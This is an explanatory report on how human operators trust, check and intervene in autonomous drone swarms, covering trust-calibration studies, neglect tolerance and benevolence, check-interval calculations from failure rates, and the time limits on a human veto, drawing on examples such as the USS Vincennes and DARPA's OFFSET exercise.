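Why people trust the swarm also matters. *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) reports on 32 people who worked under different levels of reliability and transparency. Transparency means how well the operator can see what the swarm is doing and why. Trust based on either was associated with more reliance and faster responses, but trust based on reliability was associated with fewer correct rejections, and trust based on transparency with more.

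One plausible explanation is that a swarm's track record gives only an average. An operator who knows that 95 recommendations in 100 are right still can't tell which five are wrong, but seeing that a recommendation rests on a blurred image from one drone gives her a reason to doubt it. Hussein and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary when people have to take part in decisions, especially when the swarm is very reliable. A commander will also be most tempted to do without transparency when the swarm is very reliable.

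### Whether failures cost more trust than successes earn

People often say that trust is lost quickly and gained slowly. Williams and colleagues tested this in 2025 by having 51 people supervise a ring of simulated robots as it searched for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres wide. They could widen the ring to cover ground faster or narrow it to detect survivors more reliably. They also did subtraction problems and reported changes in their trust in steps of five percentage points.

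The team then fitted a model to each person's reports. In its simplest form,

new trust = A × old trust + B × performance + G,

where *performance* compares the recent rate of finds with an expectation based on the search so far. It is positive when the swarm is doing better than expected and negative when it is doing worse. *A* sets how much of the old trust persists, *B* how strongly trust reacts to performance, and *G* is a constant. The model has one set of these numbers for good spells and another for bad ones, so it can represent a person who reacts more to failure.

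The participants fell into three groups. The first, 32.6% of them, lost trust quickly and gained it slowly. In the average model for this group, trust fell towards its lower level in a bad spell about four times as fast as it recovered in a good one. Another 8%, about four people, showed the opposite pattern. The remaining 59.2% were near the middle, and the paper calls them ambivalent.

The groups were sorted by *A* alone. On *B*, even the middle, ambivalent group reacted 2.7 times as strongly to a shortfall as to an equally large success, compared with only about 1.2 times in the model for all participants together. The model's result for the first group is also doubtful, because *B* came out negative, which taken literally means that better performance lowered their trust. It is more likely that these people were responding to something the performance measure did not capture. Failures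 therefore seem to lower trust more than successes raise it for a substantial minority, but it would be a mistake to design a display or a training course on the assumption that everyone reacts this way.

People who weigh failures more heavily than successes may never reach calibrated trust through experience alone. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) describes a model by Guo and Yang in which trust is α/(α + β). Successes add to α and failures to β, each with a weight that depends on the person. Suppose an operator starts with both at 1 and watches a swarm succeed in 90 missions out of 100. If successes and failures each count once, her trust ends at 91/102, or 89%, which is about right. If each failure counts three times, it ends at 91/122, or 75%, and would stay there after a thousand more missions with the same success rate. To correct it,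 she would need to see the swarm's actual success rate and use that instead of her impression.

### A model of an operator's trust, step by step

Software that estimated an operator's trust during a mission could warn her when that trust no longer matched the swarm's performance. *A Computational Model of Human Trust in Supervisory Control of Robotic Swarms* (Li, 2019) describes such an estimator, built from the 2018 experiment with 20 participants. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something that can't be observed directly, such as a ship's exact position, by combining a prediction with noisy measurements.

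The hidden state, *x*, is the operator's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model updates it every second using inputs, *u*, and measurements, *z*. The inputs are changes of control of the swarm, by the operator or the software, and corrective commands. Li counted a command as corrective if the participant dragged a short line, because the team's earlier work had linked short lines to dissatisfaction with the swarm and long ones to a wish to search elsewhere. The measurements record whether the swarm's performance, the scatter of its headings and the area it covers rose, fell or stayed the same.

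The first step is a prediction. Trust stays where it was unless an event shifts it:

x⁻ = x + B·u

The uncertainty about trust, *P*, grows by a small fixed amount, *Q*:

P⁻ = P + Q

Then the model compares the measurement with what it would expect at that level of trust, and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference:

new x = x⁻ + K·(z − C·x⁻)

*C* describes how trust relates to what the display shows. *K*, the gain, decides how much weight the surprise gets. With a single measurement it is

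K = P⁻·C / (C²·P⁻ + R),

where *R* is the noise in the measurement. The gain is large when the model is unsure of the operator's trust, and small when the measurements are noisy. After each correction the uncertainty shrinks again, and the cycle starts over.

For example, an operator's estimated trust is 0.60 when she issues a corrective command. If such a command lowers her estimated trust by 0.05, the prediction drops to 0.55. The display then shows improved performance, so *z* is +1. With *C* at 0.05, *P⁻* at 0.2 and *R* at 1, the gain is about 0.01. The correction is 0.01 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.55), or just under 0.01, and estimated trust rises to 0.56. Each second of improved or worsened performance moves the estimate very little, so it takes a run of them to change it much.

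Li also included a delay in the model, because people need time to notice and interpret what a swarm is doing. A delay of about ten seconds fit best. Part of this may be the time people took to move the slider, but it is still long compared with many engagements. In a final approach as short as the one in Maryland, the drones could hit while an operator was still reacting to how they looked at the start of the run.

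For each participant and kind of control, Li trained a separate model on two trials and tested it on the third. The models' typical error was between 0.10 and 0.12, slightly over two points on the slider. The team's 2020 model, which infers what matters to a person from their actions, had errors of 0.15 to 0.17, and an older model designed for a single robot had errors of 0.23 to 0.26.

That is a clear improvement on two rivals, but Li did not include a simpler forecast in which trust stays at the participant's average from the first two trials. The model starts with that average, so the simpler forecast might do nearly as well. Li also assumed that a corrective command could only lower estimated trust, so the model cannot identify someone who corrects the swarm often but trusts it completely. The model also needs ten minutes of ratings from each operator before it can start. Williams and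 colleagues found a partial solution to this last problem. Their models for groups of similar people made smaller worst-case errors than one model for everybody, so software might only need to work out which group a new operator belongs to.

To warn operators when they trust the swarm too much or too little, software would need a good estimate of both their trust and how trustworthy the swarm is at that moment. The swarm's trustworthiness may be hard to estimate during a search, because the software may be no better than the operator at detecting what the swarm has missed.

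### Cues, promises and repairs

Perkins and colleagues tried to correct people's trust with messages. In their online game, a person and one robot searched a building for ten rounds. At the end of each round, the person decided whether to add the robot's results to the team's score without seeing what it had found. The robot gained points every round in one version and lost them every round in another. From the third round on, the robot commented on its own work.

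In one version, a robot that was losing points apologised and promised to do better. The number of people who accepted its results rose from 10 to 18, although it kept losing points. In the other, a winning robot warned that it would have trouble identifying targets, and the number who accepted its results fell from 23 to 13, although it kept winning. After two rounds, people ignored the messages in both versions. These results are preliminary and concern a single robot, but they show that a message can raise trust in a robot that has not improved, or lower trust in one that is performing well.

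The effect faded quickly, but this is only partly reassuring, because participants in the game saw the score after every round and soon learned how reliable the messages were. An operator who leaves a swarm alone for an hour because its display predicts good results may learn nothing until the hour is over, so misplaced trust that lasted two rounds in the game could last two whole missions. Before a cue is added to a display, someone should check that it appears more often when the swarm is about to fail, because a cue can change operators' trust without predicting failure.

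Pang and Liu took the opposite approach and repaired the swarm. Their method assigns each drone a trust level and makes the others give less weight to the movements of any drone whose level is low. In the earlier example with six drones, suppose the healthy ones give the failing drone a fifth of the normal weight. After three rounds of averaging, they are flying at 4.7 metres a second instead of 3.7. If the fault is severe, the swarm can leave the drone behind.

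Fifty online volunteers watched videos of six simulated drones, one of which had a degraded motor. When the drones moved from one inspection site to another, average trust was 1.9 out of 5 without a repair method and 3.8 with one. When they had to divert to a car accident, average trust was 2.2 without the method and 4.1 with it. The repaired swarms held their course better, so the increase in trust was deserved here.

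Participants were also poor at diagnosing faults in the same videos. In the first task, without repair, 51% identified the part of the group that contained the failed drone, but only 11% directly picked out the drone. On average, they rated finding it as closer to "easy" than to "neutral". A related experiment, *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response* (Pang and Liu, 2020), used three tasks in sequence. Participants judged correctly whether the swarm had a fault 55% of the time in the first task, 96% in the second and 89% in the third. The errors in position and heading had to build up before people could see them. An operator who sees nothing wrong in the first few minutes and stops watching may therefore know very little about whether the swarm is working properly.

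Repair can also hide damage from the operator. Participants were less likely to report a fault in a repaired swarm, and in the diversion task the severity of the fault affected their trust in the unrepaired swarm but not in the repaired one. The motor was still broken after the repair, but an operator who sees six drones flying well will probably expect the swarm to survive another failure as easily as if all six were sound. The swarm therefore needs to report the damage separately, for instance by showing that it is flying on five good motors.

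### From students to soldiers

Almost all of this evidence, except that from the 13 pilots, comes from civilians with no experience of swarms. Hamdan and colleagues recruited through Craigslist and word of mouth. Pang and Liu used Amazon's marketplace for online piecework, paying two dollars a person in the larger of the two studies described here. A University of Melbourne advertisement for a swarm-trust study in late 2023 asked for adults with normal or corrected vision and said they needed no previous knowledge.

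The experiments differ from military use even more in their stakes than in the people involved. With ten cents at stake per target, a volunteer is hardly vulnerable in Mayer and colleagues' sense. A soldier whose unit depends on the swarm may watch it far more closely than a volunteer would. But he may also have orders to use it, or be under fire and have no time to watch it. The experiments can't show which of these would matter most, so their average levels of trust are weak evidence of how much a military operator would trust a swarm.

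Findings about perception should carry over better from students to soldiers. A soldier has no more information than a student about the targets a swarm has missed, and a fault that has barely changed the formation is hard for anyone to see on a screen. Training might help a soldier spot the fault sooner, but it can't supply information that the display leaves out. It is also fairly safe to assume that soldiers tend to relax when a system is reliable, since the Patriot crew in 2003 were professionals with lives at stake.

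Pilots and civilians seem to differ most in the pull-down effect, but the comparison is not fair because the pilots supervised four distinct aircraft in a realistic cockpit, while the civilians judged a crowd of identical robots online. A fairer test would give both groups the same large swarm with the same failures, and record when they step in as well as how they rate the swarm.

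## How long a swarm can be left alone

The decision about how long a swarm may run unwatched should rest on figures measured before the mission, because operators' impressions are a poor guide. A swarm needs an early check if its performance falls quickly or it often fails badly. A swarm that is still carrying out its last command may do better if the operator waits.

### Neglect tolerance

Neglect tolerance is how long a robot system keeps performing acceptably without human input, so it sets an upper limit on how long an operator can wait before stepping in. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use this time to measure a robot's autonomy. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, asked how a person could use the time that autonomy frees, especially to manage more robots. If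 a robot can run alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can manage ten of them in rotation, which researchers call a fan-out of ten.

*Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) warns that the fan-out is an upper bound with many practical limits, and that it applies to robots working independently. A person who commands a swarm as a single group avoids this limit, but once the operator divides the swarm, each part needs attention as if it were a separate robot (Kolling, 2017, *Human-Swarm Interaction*). Four groups of five drones can therefore be more work than one group of a hundred.

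*Minimal Oversight*, which deals with AI systems to which people delegate work, has a simple way to calculate the limit when performance declines steadily. In *Minimal Oversight* (2026), the longest expected time without intervention is a safety buffer divided by the rate of decline:

T = (current performance − minimum acceptable − allowance for uncertainty) / decline per hour

Say a swarm finds 80% of the vehicles in its area and the commander needs at least 65%. He sets aside five percentage points for uncertainty, which leaves a buffer of ten. If draining batteries and lost drones reduce the share it finds by 12 points an hour, the swarm can be left alone for 50 minutes.

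The formula works badly when performance fluctuates instead of declining steadily. In the idealised model behind it, if there is no steady decline at all, the average time before performance hits the minimum is infinite, because a few very long runs dominate the average, even though half the runs may fail quickly. *Minimal Oversight* instead recommends typical times, such as the median, which grow with the square of the buffer, so doubling the buffer quadruples them. Even the median is too generous as a limit, since half of all runs fail before it. A commander would do better to use the time that 95 runs in 100 would last.

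A swarm's neglect tolerance also varies with circumstances. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) lists factors that change it, including delay in remote operation, task difficulty, the robot's abilities, the interface and the user. A time measured in trials with expert operators on a fast link may therefore be much too long for a new operator on a slow one. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) notes that researchers often treat neglect tolerance as fixed, and describes a method for evaluating it while the system is running.

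### Neglect benevolence

Neglect benevolence is the property that a swarm performs better if the operator waits before giving the next command. The simplest example is a single robot on a straight track, starting at 0 metres and heading for a goal at 100 metres. Each second, its controller moves it a tenth of the remaining distance. The operator now wants it at 60 metres and has one command to send it there. The table shows when the robot gets within a metre of the new goal.

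| Operator sends the command after | Robot arrives after |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 39 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 9 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 52 seconds |

The controller moves the robot faster when its goal is further away. On its way to 100 metres, the robot passes the 60-metre mark at speed after about nine seconds, and if the operator commands it to 60 at that moment, it stops almost on the spot. If the operator gives that command at the start, the robot slows down much earlier and approaches the mark slowly. An operator who must have the robot at 60 metres within 15 seconds can succeed only by waiting before giving the command. Sycara reports that whole swarms, too, can meet some deadlines only if the operator waits.

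Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) defined this formally in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*. The definition takes as given how the swarm moves, a measure of performance such as time to the goal, the new goal, and a single human command. The swarm exhibits neglect benevolence if there is any state in which giving the command immediately leads to a worse result than giving it later. They proved that this happens in a class of linear systems that includes the robot on the track. Sycara, a co-author, describes the class as all stable linear time-invariant systems, roughly those that settle down by themselves, respond in proportion to their inputs, and follow rules that do not change with time.

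The proof shows that such states exist, not that waiting usually helps. If the new goal were 60 metres behind the robot, the robot would move further from it with every second of waiting, so the operator should send the command at once.

Nagavalli and colleagues applied the result to a swarm that changes shape. The robots are moving into one formation when the operator decides on another, and he can send one command to redirect them. To find the best moment, software predicts the swarm's path towards the first formation. For each moment along that path, it calculates how long the robots would need to reach the second formation and adds the time already spent waiting. It then picks the moment with the smallest total. The table above shows this calculation for one robot. In a swarm, some robots will have overshot their new places while others have yet to reach them, so the best moment is a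 compromise, often close to when the group as a whole passes nearest to the new formation. In one of Sycara's examples, the best time to send the command was after 20.6 seconds, and sending it after 10.0 seconds was too early.

An early command can also split the swarm. Sycara shows a swarm whose goal changes during a mission. When the operator redirected it immediately, it split and only four robots arrived, but when the operator delayed the command, all of them arrived. For a military swarm, splitting is more serious than arriving late, because late drones are easier to deal with than drones that have lost touch with the rest.

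Thome's student project, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014), demonstrated the principle on small wheeled robots that moved from a square into a line. Kolling expects it in most swarm behaviours, including gathering at a point, spreading out and foraging. The exact calculation is harder outside a laboratory because it requires a model of how the swarm moves and the position of every robot, and gusts of wind, crashes and broken radio links all upset the prediction. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* suggests instead estimating whether the swarm is ready for another command, using the time since the last one, how closely the robots are following the ordered direction, and how well they are staying together.

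### How well people time their commands

In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) gave people the shape-changing task and compared their timing with the calculated optimum. Participants learned to come close to the optimum, and did better when the display showed the quantities the robots were trying to agree on. Li, Nam and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, say in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* that people almost always responded before the best moment.

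Sycara suggests that the timing is hard to see because people recognise a flock by its members moving together. Robots changing formation move in different directions at different speeds, so they are hard to see as a group. The participants had one command, one known goal and nothing else to do. A military operator would often lack all three advantages, and there is no reason to expect better timing.

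Software could time the command for the operator, as Nagavalli and colleagues proposed in 2014, but the operator has to be willing to use it. Li and colleagues tested a related aid with 21 students, who planned a route for ten simulated robots as a sequence of behaviours, such as flocking east and then gathering. Eleven students could enter the durations and let software choose the behaviours. They used this option for only 25.3% of their sequences on average, and as a group they did no better than the students without it. The software took up to eight seconds to respond and sometimes led the robots into dead ends. The result is stronger evidence against this tool than against automatic timing, which the test did not include.

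Walker, Nunnally and colleagues introduced neglect benevolence in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012). They asked 21 people to steer 40 simulated robots around a square 100 metres wide with 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it together. Each time a person ordered a new heading, every robot misjudged it by a random amount, then averaged its heading with its neighbours' every two seconds. If the next command came too soon, the robots had to start reaching agreement again.

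Each participant worked once without delay and once with a delay of 10 seconds in each direction, so the effect of a command appeared on screen 20 seconds later. In a third trial the delay remained, but the display predicted where the robots would be.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

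Connectivity measures how well the robots are linked to one another, and a swarm with higher connectivity is harder to split. With the delay, people waited to see the effect of their last command, gave fewer commands and kept the swarm better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as considerable support for neglect benevolence.

The experiment is good evidence that a swarm holds together better when it gets fewer commands. It doesn't show that waiting improves the mission, because people found the most targets without delay, when they gave the most commands and had the loosest swarm. Old information evidently hurt their search more than the extra cohesion helped it. The predictive display largely removed that harm, and the number of targets found with it did not differ significantly from the number found without delay.

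Participants could also order the robots to keep a set distance from one another. This increased the area the robots covered, but if the order came too early, it disrupted their agreement on a heading. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, report two strategies that worked equally well. Some participants let the headings settle first, and others tightened the formation early and accepted a less accurate course. How long to wait therefore depends on what the operator wants from the swarm, even with the same robots and rules.

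*Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness* (Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 25 simulated robots had to gather in one place, with walls in their way. The operator could see only through the sensors of one robot at a time. When the swarm was left alone for ten minutes, 42% of its robots ended up in the largest cluster. Untrained people with this restricted view reached 51% to 59% by their third attempt, but over all their attempts they did no better than a program that issued random commands. Three experts from the development team averaged 85%. They waited 43 seconds before doing anything, while the untrained operators with the restricted view waited about three to six seconds.

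The wait gave the robots time to gather by themselves, but it was probably not the main reason for the experts' success. Untrained people with an overhead view of the whole arena started after 11.5 seconds and gathered 90%. Patience seems to be most valuable when an operator can't see what the robots are doing. Operators also seem to become more patient with experience of single robots. In interviews for *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices described stepping in when a robot had plainly stopped or was making no progress, while experienced operators gave it more time to explore. One experienced operator thought afterwards that the robot would have corrected itself if given more time.

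### An interval from a failure rate

Neglect tolerance deals with gradual decline, but much of the danger from an armed swarm comes from sudden failures. If the rate of sudden failures is known, it can be used to set a separate limit on how long the swarm can be left alone. The figures that follow are invented to illustrate the method.

Take a swarm of 50 drones, each of which has 0.001 serious failures an hour, or one in a thousand hours. A serious failure is one that could do harm by itself, such as an armed drone leaving its permitted area. A drone that simply lands with a flat battery does not count. If the failures are independent, their rates add up:

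50 × 0.001 = 0.05 failures an hour

The swarm as a whole then has one serious failure every 20 hours on average. If the rate is constant, the probability of getting through *T* hours without a failure is e^(−0.05T). A commander who accepts a 1% risk in each unsupervised interval needs this probability to be 0.99, so

T = −ln(0.99) / 0.05 = 0.201 hours,

or about 12 minutes. A swarm of 100 such drones would get six. Extra drones make a swarm better able to survive losses, but they also give it more chances to do something harmful, and on this second count a larger swarm needs a shorter interval.

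### Risk per interval and risk per mission

A 1% risk of serious failure in each 12-minute interval becomes a 33% risk over an eight-hour mission. The mission contains 40 such intervals, and the chance of getting through all of them without a serious failure is 0.99 to the 40th power, or 67%.

Checking more often doesn't by itself lower the risk for the mission, because the drones fail just as often whether or not someone is watching. If the operator checks every minute, the risk in each interval falls to 0.08%, but there are 480 intervals, so the mission's risk is still 33%. To cut that to 1% without relying on checks, the designers would have to make each drone about 40 times more reliable.

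A check reduces the risk only if the operator can see a fault and correct it before it does harm. Suppose every serious failure starts with a visible sign, such as a drone drifting off course, and does harm six minutes later. An operator who looks every 12 minutes will catch about half of these faults in time. That halves the rate of harmful failures and lowers the risk over eight hours from 33% to 18%. To catch them all, she has to look every six minutes if she can correct a fault instantly, or every five if she needs a minute to understand the problem and act.

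If a fault turns into a collision within two seconds, a check every 12 minutes has, by the same calculation, a 0.3% chance of falling within those two seconds, and even then nobody would react in time. No practical schedule of checks helps against such faults, so designers have to prevent them or make them harmless, for instance by keeping the weapons locked until a late stage of the mission.

The *Royal Majesty* is at the other extreme, since it was off course for many hours before it ran aground. The crew had ample time to catch the error, but they needed to compare the ship's position with a second source, because the faulty display would not have revealed it. The same applies to a swarm that reports its own position wrongly, because the operator's display will show every drone where it should be.

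Whoever sets a risk limit therefore needs to state whether it applies to each interval or to the whole mission. A limit of 1% per interval permits any total risk if the mission is long enough. To keep the risk over the whole eight hours to no more than 1% without changing the drones, a commander needs checks that stop about 97.5% of serious failures before they do harm.

### What a check costs

Each check takes the operator's attention from something else, and the radio traffic may help an enemy find her. The discussion so far has ignored these drawbacks, and without them constant watching would be the best policy. For faults that waste time instead of causing sudden harm, one can weigh these drawbacks against the benefit of checking.

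Imagine that a drone with a faulty camera goes on searching but finds nothing until the operator notices. Let *h* be the number of such faults per hour in the swarm, *L* the loss for each hour that a fault goes unnoticed, and *c* the cost of one check. If the operator checks every *T* hours, she pays c/T an hour for checking. A fault begins, on average, halfway between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 and the loss from faults is hLT/2 an hour. The total is

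cost per hour = c/T + hLT/2.

Checking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c / (hL)).

If each check loses 1 point, faults occur at a rate of 0.05 an hour, and an undetected fault loses 160 points an hour, the best interval between checks is √(2/8), or half an hour. Checks and faults then each account for a loss of two points an hour. An interval of 15 minutes or of an hour raises the total only from four points to five. Because of the square root, an error in the fault rate changes the best interval less than proportionally. If faults are four times as common as the planner thought, the best interval is half as long.

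The formula does not suit a wrong strike, because the loss happens all at once instead of growing until someone notices. It also holds only if every check finds the fault. If operators miss as many faults as the volunteers did in Pang and Liu's experiments, faults go unnoticed for much longer than half the interval between checks.

The swarm now has three limits on the time between checks. Its search performance stays acceptable for 50 minutes, the cost formula gives its lowest total with a check every 30 minutes, and the 1% rule allows 12. The operator should check every 12 minutes to meet the strictest limit, which raises the total from four points an hour to 5.8. If the failures that matter do harm within six minutes of the first visible sign, and the commander is counting on checks to stop them, even 12 minutes is too long.

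### Looking without commanding

Checking a swarm every 12 minutes is compatible with neglect benevolence even if the swarm takes 20 minutes to spread out over a search area, because only a new command disturbs it. The operator can check as often as the link and her attention allow, as long as she leaves at least 20 minutes between commands. Mission rules should therefore set both a maximum time between checks and a minimum time between routine commands.

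The experts in the experiment by Kapellmann-Zafra and colleagues worked in much this way. They spent more of their time than untrained operators asking for sensor readings, and less of it moving robots. Software may also do well to steer sparingly. In *Controlling the Swarm*, Yu (2026) simulated a swarm with noise and delayed communication, and had software steer a few leaders. Intermittent steering worked at least as well as continuous steering and took much less effort.

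Frequent checks tempt operators to interfere. A swarm changing formation passes through stages that look like disorder, and in the shape-changing task people tended to step in too early even when they knew that timing mattered. A display of the swarm's progress on its last command and its estimated finish time would help operators tell a swarm that is still settling from one that has gone wrong.

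The hard case is a swarm that needs a correction before it has settled. Suppose a swarm takes four minutes to settle after a change of heading. One minute after such a change, the operator sees that the leading drones will cross the boundary of their permitted area in 90 seconds. If she sends a new heading now, the swarm may split, and part of it may cross anyway. If she waits three more minutes for it to settle, the leading drones will already have crossed. She cannot send a correction that is both safe and in time, so her only remaining option is to abort.

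An abort is also a command, but it can work in an unsettled swarm if each drone can obey it without first agreeing with its neighbours. For example, each drone could lock its weapon and hover at its own preassigned height. In the experiment by Walker and colleagues, the stop command switched off the robots' motors, which is fine for wheeled robots but not for aircraft. Designers need to test the abort in the middle of a manoeuvre, because the operator will have no other way to intervene then.

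Planning can reduce how often an operator has to turn a swarm away from a boundary before it has settled. At 15 metres a second, a swarm covers 3.6 kilometres in four minutes, so keeping it at least that far from any boundary gives it time to settle. This may be impossible in a small area, and the planner then has to accept that some errors will end the mission.

Giving commands less influence over the drones can also reduce the harm from a mistaken or badly timed one. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, simulated a swarm that chose between sites as honeybees do. Traps surrounded the best site, and a simulated operator who did not know about them kept directing robots there. The swarm lost at least 80% of its robots when the operator's beacons influenced them strongly, and no more than 21% when the influence was weaker. But weaker influence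 also makes necessary corrections less effective. It would make sense to let the drones weigh an ordinary order to change course against what they have found, but to require them to obey an order to abort.

### Shared faults and changing rates

The 12-minute figure depends on the drones failing independently, and drones with the same software and the same map often won't. Suppose half of each drone's failure rate comes from causes of its own and the other half from a shared fault, such as an error in the map, that strikes all 50 at once. Each drone still has 0.001 failures an hour, but the swarm now has

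50 × 0.0005 + 0.0005 = 0.0255

incidents an hour, about half as many as before. By the same formula, the permitted interval rises to almost 24 minutes. Yet the swarm is not safer, since some of those incidents now involve 50 armed drones instead of one. If the failures were independent, the chance of ten or more drones failing in the same hour would be so small that nobody need consider it. With the shared fault it is one in 2,000. A limit that counts incidents without regard to their size will therefore reward exactly the kind of swarm that can fail all at once.

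Faults can also spread, as when one slow drone holds back its neighbours. And a swarm can fail as a group while every drone works properly, for instance by splitting in two when the drones in the middle lose contact. Adding up the failure rates of single drones leaves out such failures. If they occur at 0.05 an hour, as often as all the individual failures together, the interval drops from 12 minutes to six. Testers can measure that rate only by flying the whole swarm.

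The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, under which a swarm that has just passed a check is as reliable as it was at launch and can run for another full interval. In practice, the rate rises as batteries run down, drones wear out and the enemy learns to deceive them. If it has risen from 0.05 to 0.2 an hour by the third hour, the same 1% risk allows only three minutes between checks. A fixed 12-minute timer would then carry a risk of about 4% per interval. Jamming or a change of terrain can raise the rate just as much within seconds, and a timer set at launch cannot adjust for that.

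The failure rate is uncertain even at launch, because it is estimated from a limited number of test flights. If the planner knows only that each drone has between 0.0005 and 0.002 serious failures an hour, the permitted interval could be anywhere from 6 to 24 minutes. An interval based on a mid-range failure rate would exceed the 1% limit if the true rate were near the top, so until better tests narrow the range, the longest interval that keeps to the limit is 6 minutes.

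## Whether the operator can step in usefully

Checking a swarm helps only if the operator can still do something about what she sees. Under a veto, where an attack goes ahead unless she stops it, she has to notice the problem, understand it, decide, and get an order to the drones before the harm occurs. The veto is real only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to deliver the order < time until harm.

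The time needed to intervene runs from the first sign of trouble at the swarm until the drones have obeyed the operator's command. A delay in the picture the operator sees adds to the time it takes to notice the trouble, and the drones may not obey until some seconds after the operator presses the button.

### A real veto and an empty one

Suppose a swarm has chosen a vehicle to attack and marks it on the operator's screen 90 seconds before the first drone will reach it. The vehicle is an ambulance. The operator takes 15 seconds to look at the mark, 30 seconds to recognise the ambulance and 10 seconds to decide, and the drones take 5 seconds to receive the abort and turn away. This adds up to 60 seconds, so she can stop the attack with 30 seconds to spare.

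A slow link reduces that margin twice, by delaying both the data sent to the operator's screen and the commands she sends back. With a delay of 10 seconds in each direction, as in the experiment by Walker and colleagues, the total rises to 80 seconds.

Response times also vary. If her total averages 60 seconds with a standard deviation of 20, and the times follow a bell curve, about one veto in 15 will come too late, or nearly one in three with the slow link. A test that reports only the average response time would make the veto look safer than it is.

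An operator who formally supervises a weapon defending a ship or a base at close range can have too little time to veto an attack. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air defence systems, puts the time from detecting a target to engaging it at around six seconds for several of these weapons in automatic mode, including the Goalkeeper and the Pantsir-S1. An exceptionally quick operator might need two seconds to notice a mistake, three to understand it and one to decide, plus one for the order to take effect. The total is seven seconds, by which time the weapon would already have fired.

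Having enough time does not guarantee a good decision. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47, and the crew decided to fire at 10:51. They believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, but it was climbing. According to *Meaning-less Human Control*, the mistake seems to have come from the display. The ship's combat system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. A nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had the same radar data, and its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

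The captain of the *Vincennes* had to approve the shot before it was fired, rather than step in to stop it, but an operator with a veto has to understand the situation just as well. The crew's four minutes, far longer than the 60 seconds in the ambulance example, did not help them because they were looking at the wrong aircraft's altitude.

### How many robots one person can serve

So far the operator has had only one problem to deal with. If several arrive together, she also has to get to each one, and the wait counts towards her time to notice. The formula for the fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage in rotation, is

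fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is the robot's neglect tolerance, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working properly again. The formula adds one to count the robot she is working on. In the earlier example, where each robot runs alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the total is ten robots.

The formula assumes that the robots need the operator one at a time. If a gust of wind upsets all ten in the same minute, she reaches the last one nine minutes later. Drones in a swarm are especially likely to need help at the same time, because they share software and react to one another. They also don't stay corrected while she works through the rest, because correcting one drone changes what its neighbours do. The formula also assumes that every interaction helps, but a swarm that is still settling may do worse if she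 interrupts it.

The formula can also be far too pessimistic. It implies that one person who needs a minute per robot could manage 100 robots only if each ran alone for 99 minutes, which is several times the battery life of a small quadcopter. But a swarm commander can send forty drones to search a street with one order. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that the number of robots one person can manage varies so much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour that naming a single figure is impractical.

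The best evidence on supervising large swarms comes from OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that tested swarms in mock towns at US Army bases. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on its last field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. On the main days, one commander in a virtual-reality headset directed 81 to 93 real quadcopters and ground robots, plus at least 30 simulated ones. The commander, who could not see the town directly, launched a prepared mission plan, then sent groups of vehicles on set tasks such as surveying a building. In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares these tasks to the plays that a quarterback picks and adjusts in American football.

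Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload on a scale of 0 to 100 from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) were 60 or higher, which counted as overload. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title.

They have shown that one person can keep such a swarm busy for hours without lasting exhaustion, but not that this person could stop a wrong attack. The targets and civilians in the mock town were printed tags, which the drones' cameras read like bar codes, so the commander rarely had to judge what a vehicle or a person was. In the ambulance example, making that judgment took half of the operator's time.

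Overload also came at bad moments. On the day when distinguished visitors watched and the team launched everything it could, 16% of the estimates showed overload during the visit and under 5% did afterwards. The longest spell came a day later, while the commander struggled with a failing radio network. A fault that began at a random moment would have had about a 3% chance of coming during overload. The true chance is probably higher, because high winds, mass launches and network failures cause both faults and overload. A four-minute spell is also much longer than the 90 seconds the operator had to save the ambulance.

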